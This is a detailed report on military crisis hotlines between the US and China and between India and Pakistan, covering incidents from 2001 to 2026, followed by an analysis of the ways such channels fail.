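Almost every exchange between Washington and Beijing requires a new political decision, unlike the preauthorised messages sent through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The channel is therefore most likely to fail on the first day of a crisis, when Chinese leaders are angry or have not yet settled on an explanation. Beijing can also refuse a call by not replying.

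Scheduled calls can still help when officials have days to act. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared a US attack before the presidential election. On the 28th and 29th, officials of the two militaries held the first meeting of the crisis communication working group by video link and agreed, the South China Morning Post reported, on the need for "timely communication during a crisis". On the 30th General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, by phone that no attack was coming. Milley called again on 8 January 2021, two days after rioters stormed the US Capitol, to say that the American government was stable. It is hard to know how much Li believed, but the calls addressed the kind of false fear that crisis channels are meant to remove.

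### Twelve hours in April 2001

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft about 110 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter's pilot, Wang Wei, died. The 24 Americans sent distress calls and landed their damaged aircraft at a military airfield on Hainan without permission.

The US ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded American forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers personally. He and his staff telephoned the Chinese foreign and defence ministries for hours without reaching anyone who would talk. About twelve hours passed before an assistant foreign minister received him. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state who sent the message to Moscow on 11 September that year, later said it was hard to get the Chinese to answer the telephone on very difficult issues.

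When a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, the two countries had a telephone line between their leaders but not yet one between their defence ministries. Neither President George W. Bush nor President Jiang Zemin used the leaders' line, and the two governments settled the dispute through the US embassy in Beijing. China released the American crew after eleven days, when Washington wrote that it was "very sorry" about the Chinese pilot's death and about the US plane landing without clearance.

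The delay probably had more to do with Chinese politics than with equipment. Chinese commanders blamed the American aircraft for the collision, and nobody below the leadership could safely say otherwise until Jiang had taken a position. A better telephone line would have reached the same officials. The delay did limited harm because the aircraft was on the ground and nobody was shooting. A twelve-hour silence would have been frightening if the collision had happened during a confrontation over Taiwan, with both sides' missiles on alert.

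### Pelosi and the balloon

Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. China claims the island as its territory and treats such visits as support for independence. It responded with large military exercises, and on 5 August it cancelled talks between regional commanders, defence policy talks and maritime safety talks. It had also frozen military contacts after American arms sales to Taiwan in 2008 and 2010.

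The list of suspensions that China published that month covered meetings and did not include the defence line, though some accounts, among them UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, say that Beijing suspended "the hotline". For a few months, top-level contacts fared better than those at lower levels. In November 2022 Biden met Xi in Bali, and Austin met Wei in Cambodia.

In late January 2023 a large Chinese balloon drifted over Alaska, Canada and the continental United States. Washington called it a spying device, and Beijing called it a civilian airship that the wind had blown off course. The State Department raised the matter with the Chinese embassy on 1 February. On 4 February an American fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina, and the Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Austin and Wei. Beijing declined, and its defence ministry said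 a few days later that shooting down the balloon had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

War over the downed balloon was unlikely, and the embassy channel stayed open after Wei's refusal. But a call could have helped identify three more objects that American fighters shot down over Alaska, Canada and Lake Huron between 10 and 12 February, because a Chinese general could have said whether they were China's. Officials later concluded that they were most likely private or research balloons. Biden said afterwards that Xi had not known where the first balloon was. If that is right, Wei may not have been allowed to say anything.

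In spring 2023 the Pentagon said that Beijing had declined or ignored more than a dozen requests for senior contacts since 2021, so the refusals had started well before Nancy Pelosi's August 2022 trip to Taiwan. In June 2023 China's new defense minister, Li Shangfu, refused to meet US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin at a conference in Singapore, though the two shook hands at dinner. Washington had sanctioned Li in 2018 for buying Russian weapons, and Beijing wanted the sanctions lifted first. CIA director William Burns had quietly visited Beijing in May, so the back channel was working even though the military one was not.

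### Why Beijing distrusts the lines

Chinese officials have a serious argument for behaving this way. American ships and aircraft patrol off China's coast every day, and the Chinese navy does nothing comparable off California. All the best-known incidents between the two militaries at sea and in the air happened near China. At the Singapore conference, Li asked why that was and answered that foreign forces should stay away. On this view, a government that wants to avoid crises should remove their causes, and offering a hotline instead amounts to asking China to put up with the patrols.

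Chinese officials and scholars have often compared crisis lines to a seat belt that encourages a speeding driver to go faster. An American commander deciding how close to fly to the Chinese coast weighs the value of the intelligence against the risk of a collision and the risk that a collision escalates. A reliable line lowers the risk of escalation, which favours flying closer or more often. Economists call this moral hazard. The fear of escalation also protects China by restraining an American navy that was for decades much stronger than its own, and China gives up some of that protection if it makes incidents safer.

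Rules for encounters also have a legal drawback for China. It claims a right to restrict foreign military activity in its exclusive economic zone, which extends 200 nautical miles from the coast, and most other states reject the claim. Each agreed procedure for meeting American aircraft there makes their presence look more normal.

Beijing thinks the real danger is Taiwan. Magnier reported in the South China Morning Post that when Foreign Minister Wang Yi visited Washington in October 2023, he "scoffed" at a question about military guard rails and said the best one would be for the United States to keep its historical commitments on Taiwan. An analyst Magnier quotes says Beijing sees crisis mechanisms as "ways for the United States to constrain Chinese actions". A war over Taiwan would probably result from a deliberate decision, which a hotline does little to prevent.

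The American reply is that accidents happen whatever the policy. Beijing did not order Wang Wei to collide with an American plane, and a tired pilot could still misjudge a turn even if Washington halved its patrols near China. Washington and Moscow signed their agreement on incidents at sea during the Vietnam War, without first settling what each navy could do near the other's territory. China's forces also now travel much further from home. In February 2025 Chinese warships held a live-fire exercise between Australia and New Zealand with so little warning that airliners had to change course. Austin said in Singapore that "dialogue is not a reward" in response to the practice of withholding calls.

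The seat-belt argument, that crisis lines encourage risk-taking, seems weak for the lines that actually exist. A line can encourage risk-taking only if commanders expect it to work, and no American commander could have counted on one that Beijing answers only when it chooses. American patrols also continued through the fifteen months when the talks were suspended. This is an imperfect test, since Washington would not have wanted to appear to give in, but it offers no sign that the talks had encouraged the patrols.

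The evidence for another part of the Chinese case is stronger. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to the autumn of 2023, more than in the previous decade. American officials said that the number fell sharply after Biden and Xi met that November. Much of the danger evidently resulted from policy, and a political bargain reduced it faster than any hotline could have. The lines still matter for the remaining dangers, including collisions like the one that killed Wang Wei.

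### The agreement of November 2023

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 and agreed to resume the cancelled talks and the senior calls. General Charles Brown, Milley's successor, spoke to his Chinese counterpart in December. The policy talks restarted in January and the maritime talks in April. Austin and the new Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, held their first call on 16 April 2024. *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* (Robertson, 2024) described it as one of many such conversations. Austin and Dong met in Singapore at the end of May, the first meeting of the two countries' defence chiefs in 18 months, and planned a session of the crisis communication group before the end of the year, according to Semafor. In September the American commander in the Pacific, Admiral Samuel Paparo, spoke by video to the general commanding China's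 Southern Theatre Command, which covers the South China Sea.

China refused again a year later, in November 2024, when Dong declined to meet Austin in Laos, again citing arms sales to Taiwan (Robertson, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, 2024). In November 2023 the two governments had held their first meeting on nuclear arms control in years, but China declined to hold another for the same reason, according to the Arms Control Association.

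But this time the maritime officers kept meeting. They have met twice a year since April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. Beijing had punished Washington in 2022 by stopping nearly all regular military contact, and in 2024 it withheld a minister's meeting and the nuclear talks. The continued maritime meetings may be the most useful change since the Woodside summit, because the officers who discuss near misses are the most likely to prevent another.

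### The missile notice of September 2024

On 25 September 2024 China fired an intercontinental missile with a dummy warhead from Hainan into the South Pacific. It was the first such Chinese test over the Pacific since 1980. China usually tests its long-range missiles over its own territory, on steep paths that end in the western deserts, so American warning crews had no recent experience of one flying out over the ocean.

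A Pentagon spokeswoman confirmed that the United States had received some advance notice from Beijing, and called it a good thing that could help to prevent misunderstanding. Japan's government said that it had received no notice, only a warning to shipping about falling space debris.

No agreement with the United States obliged China to give this notice. It served the same purpose as those exchanged by the American and Russian centres, but China decided what to include and how early to send it, during a month when relations between the two militaries were unusually good. China gave notice again, only hours ahead, of its submarine missile test in July 2026. The two tests suggest that Beijing sees value in notifying the Americans but does not want to be obliged to do so. China has given notice twice without a treaty and could presumably do so on a schedule, so the obstacle to a launch agreement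 looks political.

### Busan, Washington, Shenzhen

Contacts recovered slowly after Donald Trump returned to office. Pete Hegseth, his defence secretary, first spoke to Dong in September 2025 and met him in Kuala Lumpur on 31 October, the day after Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea. TRT World's *US vows to 'stoutly defend' interests as China signals readiness* reported that the Pentagon had been pressing for more conversations between regional commanders and more openness about China's nuclear forces. Hegseth then announced that he and Dong had agreed to "set up military-to-military channels to deconflict and de-escalate" (TRT World's *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels to ease tensions*). The Standard's *US seeks to reboot military channels with China after Trump Xi meet* noted that such channels had existed for years. In December the two sides held their nineteenth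 round of policy talks, where the American delegate asked for a wider range of contacts, according to the U.S. Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense).

The meetings became more frequent in 2026. Around the start of September, Paparo met General Yang Zhibin in Canada. Yang commands the Eastern Theatre, which covers the Taiwan Strait, so he is the Chinese commander an American admiral would most need to reach in a war over Taiwan. Xi made a state visit to Washington later that month. When it ended, Beijing announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible" (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)).

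The crisis communication group then met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), which relays the American statement, calls the meeting annual and reports that officials discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate. The Chinese defence ministry counted it as the fourth, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). By that count, the group has met less than once a year since October 2020. A senior colonel led the Chinese delegation and a mid-ranking civilian official led the American one. The maritime officers met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, where they settled their agenda for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*.

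The memorandum was still unsigned in early December. Work on it was continuing slowly, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The South China Morning Post's sources, as relayed by Taiwan's United Daily News, attribute the delay to disagreement among the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department about what the memorandum should cover. One source thinks Beijing wants to finish it while the Americans are still arguing over how far to cooperate with China.

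Beijing has not explained its new enthusiasm. The memorandum would suit Xi's wish for what he calls a constructive relationship of "strategic stability", for which he and Trump agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to draw up an action plan (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). A Chinese navy that sails further from home also has more accidents of its own to worry about. Or Beijing may simply find it cheap to sign a document that nobody has made public. (The presidents also discussed military AI, according to Lawder and Chiacu's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).)

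Even a signed memorandum might not involve officials senior enough to manage a crisis. According to United Daily News, a Chinese analyst said that the working groups are too junior and that the maritime talks deal only with tactical events such as close passes between ships or aircraft. They would be of little use in a crisis over Taiwan or Korea, or one that involved nuclear weapons. Interfax reports that, according to another source, there was still no "institutionalised" crisis management system at the level of the top leaders. The Arms Control Association reports that American and Chinese officials have met on nuclear weapons in 2026 only quietly, on the margins of international gatherings, to discuss an American allegation that China has resumed nuclear testing.

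For now the two presidents are making up for the missing system themselves. They had met three times in 2026 by November and planned a fourth meeting for December. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The weakness of this arrangement is that it depends on the two men. Trump's party lost both houses of Congress in November, and analysts told CNA that he now has less room to deliver what he promises. Visits to China by Hegseth and Paparo were under discussion that month, but the Chinese ministry would not confirm them. Paparo would be the first US Pacific commander to visit since 2015. China cut or limited military contacts over Taiwan in 2008, 2010, 2022 and 2024, and neither government has said that the memorandum would oblige it to take a call after the next arms sale.

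## India and Pakistan: a military hotline tested in the fighting of May 2025

India and Pakistan have kept their military line while breaking off almost everything else, whereas Beijing has often withheld military calls to show displeasure. By 2025 each had gone almost six years without a high commissioner, their equivalent of an ambassador, in the other's capital. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in the Indian-administered part of Kashmir, and India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Within days each had expelled more of the other's diplomats. Pakistan closed its airspace and stopped trade, and India suspended the 1960 treaty that divides the rivers of the Indus basin, but the two armies kept talking.

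### The channels

The main line, between the two directors general of military operations, dates from 1971. Walker and Facini note that it had a reputation for being noisy and unreliable, and that the two armies appear to have moved it to fibre-optic cable. The Indian Express' *Two meetings in last 3 months* reports that the two chiefs speak once a week, usually on a Tuesday. Staff officers probably make many of the routine calls, since TRT World's *Pakistani and Indian military commanders trade barbs over border shelling* described a 2017 call between the chiefs as rare. Pakistan's chief had called to accuse Indian troops of deliberately shooting at civilians across the Line of Control, the de facto border in Kashmir. His Indian counterpart replied that they fired only because Pakistan was helping militants to cross. Each army then published its own account of the call.

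The two armies have also used the line to reach agreements. In February 2021 the two chiefs issued a joint statement recommitting their armies to the 2003 ceasefire, and firing across the border fell sharply, Nukta reports. Around the same time, it emerged that India's national security adviser, Ajit Doval, had been in secret contact with his Pakistani counterpart and with Pakistan's army chief. The politicians had probably agreed to renew the ceasefire before the officers announced it.

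In 2004 the two governments agreed on a second line, between their foreign ministries, to explain a nuclear incident or clear up a misunderstanding in a crisis. Walker and Facini say that experts assume it is obsolete, but they cite an article from 1998, so its condition is unclear. They could not establish whether a counter-terrorism hotline agreed in 2011 had ever opened. The counter-terrorism hotline would have been the natural place to discuss the Pahalgam attack.

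Three written agreements support the hotlines. Under one signed in 1988, neither side may attack the other's nuclear installations, and the two governments exchange lists of the covered sites and their coordinates each 1 January. The lists include reactors, enrichment plants and stores of radioactive material, but not air bases or command centres. A 2005 agreement requires at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests, compared with the one day that Washington and Moscow give each other, but does not cover cruise missiles. Under a 2007 agreement, each side must immediately tell the other about any nuclear weapon accident that could spread radioactivity or raise the risk of nuclear war.

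### The stray missile of March 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile, which crossed into Pakistan and came down near the town of Mian Channu, about 120 kilometres from the border. It was unarmed and killed nobody. Pakistani radar tracked it, but it spent less than four minutes in Pakistani airspace, so India could not have explained it by phone before it landed.

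India could have called in the hours after the launch but apparently did not. Pakistan's military described the intrusion to reporters the next evening, and the country's foreign ministry summoned the senior Indian diplomat in Islamabad. On 11 March, two days after the launch, the Indian defence ministry said that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had fired the missile, and called the incident deeply regrettable. This statement is the earliest explanation India is known to have given Pakistan.

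Bloomberg reported the following week that India had not used the hotline between the army commanders, and that its air force had focused on shutting down other missiles to prevent another launch. It also reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile back, but held off because its first assessment suggested that something was wrong. Pakistani officials complained publicly that India had not informed them immediately. Neither government has mentioned a private message from India, so the hotline almost certainly went unused when it could have helped most.

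No agreement clearly obliged India to call Pakistan, because the missile was not a ballistic missile on a test flight and India does not describe the BrahMos as a nuclear weapon. The hotline also belongs to the two armies, and this missile belonged to the air force. But an Indian officer could still have called, and India could have said the launch was an accident before it knew the cause. In August 2022 India dismissed three air force officers over the launch.

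Pakistan had good reason to doubt that this was an attack. The border truce of 2021 was holding, and firing a single unarmed missile in peacetime would have made little military sense. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026), based on 30 interviews with Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials, warns that a similar accident during the fighting of 2025, when India was firing BrahMos missiles at Pakistan, could have looked deliberate and led to immediate retaliation.

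### 7 to 9 May 2025

At 1:05 a.m. on 7 May (all times are Indian, half an hour ahead of Pakistan's), India began to strike nine sites it called terrorist camps, two of them deep in Pakistan's Punjab province. It avoided Pakistani military targets. Indian ministers later said that at about 1:35, minutes after the strikes ended, India used the hotline to tell Pakistan what it had hit and that it did not want the conflict to grow. According to India's director general of military operations, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, the Pakistani side brusquely rebuffed him and said a severe response was on its way.

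If that account is right, the hotline worked as intended, because the message was prompt and Pakistan evidently understood it. The message changed nothing because Pakistan objected to the strikes themselves, whatever their targets. Pakistani forces shot down several Indian aircraft within hours, probably up to four, according to *Four Days in May* (2025), a reconstruction of the fighting by the political scientist Christopher Clary, published by the Stimson Center.

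The next two days were more confusing. India reported Pakistani drones and missiles at 15 places on the night of 7 May and at 36 the following night. Pakistan's military spokesmen denied that Pakistan had carried out these attacks. When Indian drones hit air-defence radars in Pakistan on the morning of 8 May, India presented this as retaliation in kind, but the Pakistani public saw a second unprovoked attack. Fabricated videos and audio clips added to the confusion, including some of Indian officials apologising and Pakistani leaders admitting defeat.

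McClafferty's interviewees said the two armies used the hotline throughout the crisis. It had gone unused in several earlier crises, partly because each side feared the other would use it to deceive. Nobody has published what the officers said to each other about the drones, and the Indian message of 7 May is the only one from these three days whose content is public. There is little sign of other direct contact. Pakistan had named its intelligence chief, Asim Malik, as national security adviser a week before the strikes, which gave Doval a counterpart. On 8 May Pakistani ministers said the two advisers were in touch, but a day later the Pakistani military said they had not spoken directly.

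### 10 May, hour by hour

The fighting escalated sharply on the night of 9 May, when India struck at least eleven sites, most of them air bases, and Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles at Indian bases. The most dangerous target was the Nur Khan air base near Islamabad, which lies just over a mile from the headquarters that plans Pakistan's use of nuclear weapons, according to BusinessWorld. Pakistani commanders could have taken the strike for an attempt to disable their nuclear command. Former Indian officers told McClafferty that it was not aimed at nuclear facilities, but no published account reports that India said so on the hotline that night. The strike did not violate the 1988 agreement, which does not protect sites like Nur Khan.

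The table follows the Stimson Center's chronology, which draws on a timeline that Indian officials reportedly gave to parliament. The account of the two later waves of Indian strikes comes from General Anil Chauhan, then India's most senior officer, as reported in ABP Live's *'India Kept Pakistan Waiting'*.

| Indian time, 10 May | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1:40 a.m. | Missile strikes on air bases begin |
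| 2:30 to 3:00 | India hits Nur Khan (accounts differ on the time) |
| 8:00 | Reuters reports that Pakistan's prime minister has called a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons |
| 8:30 | Washington announces that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, has spoken to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir |
| 9:15 | Pakistan's director general of military operations, Major General Kashif Abdullah, rings the hotline; Ghai does not take the call |
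| 10:00 | India launches another wave of strikes |
| 10:38 | The two sides reportedly talk briefly about a feared Indian attack on Karachi's port |
| 11:00 | Pakistan's defence minister says that no nuclear meeting is scheduled |
| 11:30 | Washington announces that Rubio has spoken to India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar |
| Shortly after noon | Pakistan's mission in New Delhi repeats the request for a hotline call |
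| 1:00 p.m. | India launches another wave of strikes |
| 1:15 | Abdullah and Ghai speak briefly |
| 3:30 | They speak again and agree to stop |
| 5:00 | The ceasefire takes effect |
| 5:25 | Donald Trump announces it |
| About 6:00 | India announces it |

Six and a quarter hours passed between Abdullah's first attempt and the agreement. The official Indian explanation is that Ghai was in meetings, but Clary thinks New Delhi was probably deciding what he should say. In August 2026 Chauhan, by then retired, said that India had carried out less than half of its plans when Pakistan called, and that it continued until the afternoon "because we wanted the victory to be more decisive", according to India TV's *'Pakistan wanted a ceasefire, India kept it waiting'*.

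Chauhan has an interest in making India look dominant, but his account fits the timeline better than the story about meetings. It also shows a danger in depending on a single line. Pakistan was trying to stop the fighting through the proper channel but could not tell whether India was still deliberating or preparing something worse. The reported call about Karachi suggests that Pakistani officers feared something worse.

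### Did the line or the Americans end it?

India says the ceasefire was a bilateral agreement that Pakistan requested and the two officers reached on the hotline. Pakistan thanked the United States for arranging it, and Trump said it followed "a long night of talks" mediated by Washington. Each country's account supports its position on outside mediation. India has insisted since 1972 on settling disputes with Pakistan without outsiders, while Pakistan has long wanted outside involvement over Kashmir.

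The sequence of calls partly supports both sides. Rubio had spoken to Munir before Abdullah first called on the hotline, and Clary thinks Rubio secured Pakistan's agreement to seek a ceasefire in that conversation or in one with the foreign minister shortly afterwards. Indian government sources told NDTV that Washington "practically ordered" Pakistan to use the military line, which is hard to reconcile with the Americans having had no role. When Rubio told Jaishankar that Pakistan was willing to seek a ceasefire, Jaishankar reportedly answered that any proposal must come through the military channel.

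The Americans probably got Pakistan to call, and the two officers made the agreement. American pressure may also have made India more willing to stop, but the evidence for that is thinner, and Chauhan says India stopped when it had done enough. An official involved in the diplomacy told Egypt Independent (2025) that Pakistan had received American "assurances" that India would keep to the ceasefire, and the hotline could not have provided those.

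The hotline was better at setting terms. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, described a halt to all firing and military action on land, in the air and at sea from 5 p.m. (Michigan Public, 2025), and neither side has disputed these terms. Rubio announced that the two governments had also agreed to talks on "a broad set of issues at a neutral site", but India quickly denied this. Clary calls the United States an "imperfect telephone" in these hours, because each side heard the other's position through a third party that wanted a deal.

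### Since the ceasefire

Explosions were reported in Indian-held Kashmir within hours of the ceasefire, and Misri accused Pakistan of repeated violations. The next day India used the hotline to say it would respond to any further violations. Pakistan denied the violations, according to TRT World's *Military officials of India, Pakistan to discuss next steps as ceasefire holds*. The night of 11 May was quiet.

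Abdullah and Ghai were due to speak at noon on 12 May but spoke at about 5 p.m. The Week's *‘Short, impolite’ chat* (2025) attributes the delay to Pakistan's wish to discuss matters outside the officers' military mandate. Officials on both sides nevertheless called the conversation "constructive", according to India Today NE's *India, Pakistan agree to troop reduction in forward areas after high-level talks* (2025). The two men agreed that neither side would fire "a single shot" and that both would reduce their forward troops.

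The weekly calls continued into 2026. The two governments also exchanged their lists of nuclear sites as usual on 1 January 2026, and the 2005 agreement on missile tests was still in operation that August. India sometimes used other channels in place of those it had suspended. In August 2025, for example, it warned Pakistan of floods through its high commission in Islamabad because it was no longer using the river treaty's commission.

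Relations have otherwise stayed bad. In September 2026 an Indian and a Pakistani warship collided in the north Arabian Sea. India said the Pakistani ship had approached at high speed, breaching a 1991 agreement that requires the two navies' vessels to stay three nautical miles apart, according to Hindustan Times' *India protests Pakistan warship collision* (2026). By citing the agreement, which also requires notice of major exercises, India treated it as still binding sixteen months after the two countries had fired missiles at each other. In October Pakistan accused Indian forces of killing two unarmed civilians at the border, India replied that those involved had crossed illegally, and each government summoned the other's top diplomat, according to CNA's *India, Pakistan summon top diplomats over border incident* (2026).

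The military line has probably survived because it commits neither government to anything. Indian leaders say that "terror and talks can't go together", but a call between two officers about firing on the border does not count as talks. Pakistan loses nothing by it either. The weekly call is also between two officers with the same job, who need no new political decision to hold it. Washington and Beijing have no such routine, and India and China have failed to agree on one. A regular call between officers of equal rank is therefore worth setting up while relations allow it, as it may be the last channel to close when governments are barely speaking.

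However, a hotline between two armies has limited reach, because the accident of 2022, most of the long-range strikes of 2025 and the collision of 2026 involved missiles, aircraft, drones or ships. The officers who use it can pass on an offer to stop fighting but cannot decide to accept one, as the hours after 9:15 on 10 May showed.

Some Indian officials also want a political channel to manage escalation after another attack. The Indian Express reported in 2026 that retired generals and diplomats from the two countries had met twice in three months, and that Doval's office knew Pakistan was willing to open a back channel. New Delhi had not yet decided whether to agree. One source thought direct contact would also help keep Trump out of the next crisis.

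## How channels break and what would harden them

The line between the Indian and Pakistani armies worked throughout the fighting of May 2025, but Pakistan still waited hours for an Indian general to come to it. A channel can fail even when its equipment works. *To the Point of Failure* (Walker and Wehsener, 2022) sorts failures into four classes. Operational failures come from neglect and lost skills, and accidental ones come from breakdowns, storms and leaders who happen to be out of reach. Adversarial failures come from attacks on the channel. Institutional failures occur when a government has a working line and does not use it.

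Walker and Wehsener wrote for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank that has produced much of the public work on this subject. It also promotes CATALINK, a proposed new network for leaders, which gives it a reason to find fault with the old lines. Its latest report came out in November 2026. Murphy (2026) asks in *Lost Signals* whether leaders can still trust the hotlines of the 1960s and their successors when they need them most, examines the threat from new technologies, and recommends both political and technical repairs. Most recorded failures are more mundane.

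### Neglect and lost skills

On 11 September 2001 NORAD, the command that guards North American airspace, asked three times for someone from the civil aviation authority to join the Pentagon's emergency conference call. An official joined at 10:17 a.m., after all four hijacked aircraft had crashed. Bracken writes in *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3* that this official knew nothing about either side's emergency procedures and could not reach colleagues who did. The telephones worked, and everyone on the call was American and spoke English. The same confusion between two hostile governments would probably take longer to clear up.

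Neglect shows in a line's routine traffic well before a crisis. Test messages go unanswered, or the answer takes ten minutes where it used to take one. Experienced operators leave, and their successors have only ever sent tests. The hourly exchange between Washington and Moscow would reveal a dead circuit quickly, but it does not check whether the operator knows whom to wake in a crisis, because a test message such as a passage of Chekhov does not require waking anyone. Outsiders seldom learn of these problems. Walker and Wehsener point out that officials may hide such failures out of embarrassment, and that technicians often fix the broken part without asking why it broke.

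Shortages of linguists are another weak point, and software may help. *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications* (Steins, 2025) cites an expert with experience of the American notification centre, who described efforts there to use AI tools for translation and for spotting threats. But translators who mostly check a machine's work may translate slowly when it fails.

### Outages and leaders out of reach

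In November 1961 Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and missiles, simultaneously lost contact with NORAD and with three radar systems that watched for Soviet missiles. An attack could have had the same effect, so the command put bomber crews on alert. The crew of a bomber already flying near one of the radars, at Thule in Greenland, confirmed by radio that the station was still there. Engineers later found that the circuits, which everyone had believed to be independent, all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

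The bomber's radio helped because it shared nothing with the circuits that had failed. The notification centre gave Washington the same kind of backup route in 2001. A shared relay like the one in Colorado causes no trouble until it stops, so operators can find the weakness only by shutting off the main route on purpose and checking whether the backup carries the traffic.

Sometimes the equipment works but the leader can't be reached. Putin telephoned Bush on 11 September 2001 because he was worried about the higher American alert level, but the White House was struggling to reach Air Force One and could not connect him. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, spoke to Putin instead, and the call went well because she had the standing to explain an alert to a foreign president. A government that has not decided who may stand in for its leader is vulnerable to this failure, and a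 drill that times how long the leader takes to reach a terminal would reveal the problem.

### Sabotage, jamming and intrusion

North Korea blew up its joint liaison office with South Korea in June 2020, about a week after it stopped answering the South's routine daily calls. In this case, the missed test calls gave advance warning.

Attackers can also disable a channel without meaning to. At the start of the 2022 invasion, Russian military hackers knocked out modems on a commercial satellite network that Ukrainian forces used, and thousands of customers elsewhere in Europe lost their connections. A hotline that rents capacity on a commercial satellite could fail in the same way. Armies attack communications early in most wars, and Bracken argues that their plans ignore how such attacks affect escalation.

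Jamming a hotline is easy to notice, but intrusion is harder to detect because a spy wants the line to keep working and will try to leave no sign. Walker and Wehsener note that many states would rather have a sensitive message fail to arrive than have a rival read it. Those states will leave a line idle if they merely suspect a spy has broken into it.

A government that loses contact in a crisis also has to work out why. *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes an exercise the think tank ran in Geneva in February 2026, in which diplomats and technical experts played four fictional nuclear-armed countries. It began with damage to undersea cables that cut internet and secure military links, and more faults followed. The players became less and less able to tell deliberate deception from technical failure, and turned to social media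 and public speeches, which nobody fully believed. These findings are preliminary and come from one game, run by an organisation that promotes a remedy for the problem. But Strategic Air Command had the same difficulty interpreting failures in its radar warning system in 1961.

### Refusals and easier alternatives

A channel can fail because one side declines to use it. In February 2019 Indian and Pakistani aircraft fought over Kashmir, and Pakistan captured an Indian pilot. Imran Khan, then Pakistan's prime minister, told parliament that he had tried to telephone his Indian counterpart, Narendra Modi. Modi did not take the call. India was weeks from a general election, and a friendly conversation with Khan would have been hard to explain to voters. China likewise refused a call from US defense secretary Lloyd Austin after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023. Writing about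 India and Pakistan, Chatham House observes that even reliable channels depend largely on both sides wanting a resolution.

Test messages don't warn that a channel is failing, because operators keep exchanging them whatever their leaders think of each other. Better signs are how long it takes to arrange an ordinary call, whether routine requests get an answer, and whether a government replaces the attachés and liaison officers it loses. By those measures, the channel between the British and Russian militaries was failing long before Streeting complained about it.

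Leaders also abandon official lines for more convenient ones. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, used WhatsApp with ministers and foreign leaders, and changed his phone after reports that the commercial spyware Pegasus had targeted it. Each such conversation is quick and usually harmless, but eventually the dedicated line has gone unused for so long that no senior official remembers how it works.

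### After the first explosions

The Washington-Moscow line is meant to help manage a crisis, keep a war limited and end it, according to Ball's *Improving Communications Links between Moscow and Washington* (1991). The last two purposes require a line that works during a war, but Ball found serious weaknesses in the one then in use, which was not designed to survive a nuclear exchange.

Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became US defence secretary, had made a similar argument in 1987. In a passage reproduced in Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020), he wrote that the hotline could function in a nuclear war only if each side refrained from striking the other's capital. Carter thought such restraint possible, but he added that once a war had made it hard for each government to reach its own forces, reaching the enemy would be even harder.

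A nuclear weapon can also break a link from a great distance. When one explodes above the atmosphere, its gamma rays knock electrons out of the air below. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them give off a brief, powerful radio pulse that drives surges through power lines, long wires and unprotected electronics. In July 1962 an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away, and the radiation it left in orbit disabled several satellites over the following months. Smaller devices can now produce a pulse without a nuclear explosion. Steins writes in *Securing the Signal* (2025) that several states have these devices in service and could use them early in a conflict.

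Cables and satellites fail differently. The glass in a fibre-optic cable does not carry the electrical surge from a nuclear explosion, but the amplifiers along the cable and the equipment at its ends need electric power. Satellites need working ground stations, and nuclear explosions disturb the upper atmosphere, which weakens or scrambles radio signals. The United States has military satellites hardened against these conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes one constellation, in orbit since 2010, that is meant to guarantee communications for American nuclear and conventional forces. Russia has no terminals for it, and the United States is unlikely to supply them. The hotline therefore depends on ordinary links, although both countries send their launch orders over protected ones.

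How much this matters depends on the kind of war. After an all-out exchange there might be no government left to contact. If one side had used a single weapon on a battlefield, the capitals, the cables and most of the satellites would probably survive, and the existing line would work. The hard cases lie between these two, above all a war that opens with a high-altitude nuclear burst or attacks on satellites, which could leave both leaders alive but unable to reach each other.

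### Impostors

In July 2020 a Russian prankster spoke by phone with Andrzej Duda, then president of Poland, who took him for António Guterres, the UN secretary-general. The Institute for Security and Technology lists the call among deepfakes (AI-made imitations of a person's voice or image), but the prankster got through because a switchboard connected him, and there is no sign that he needed any software.

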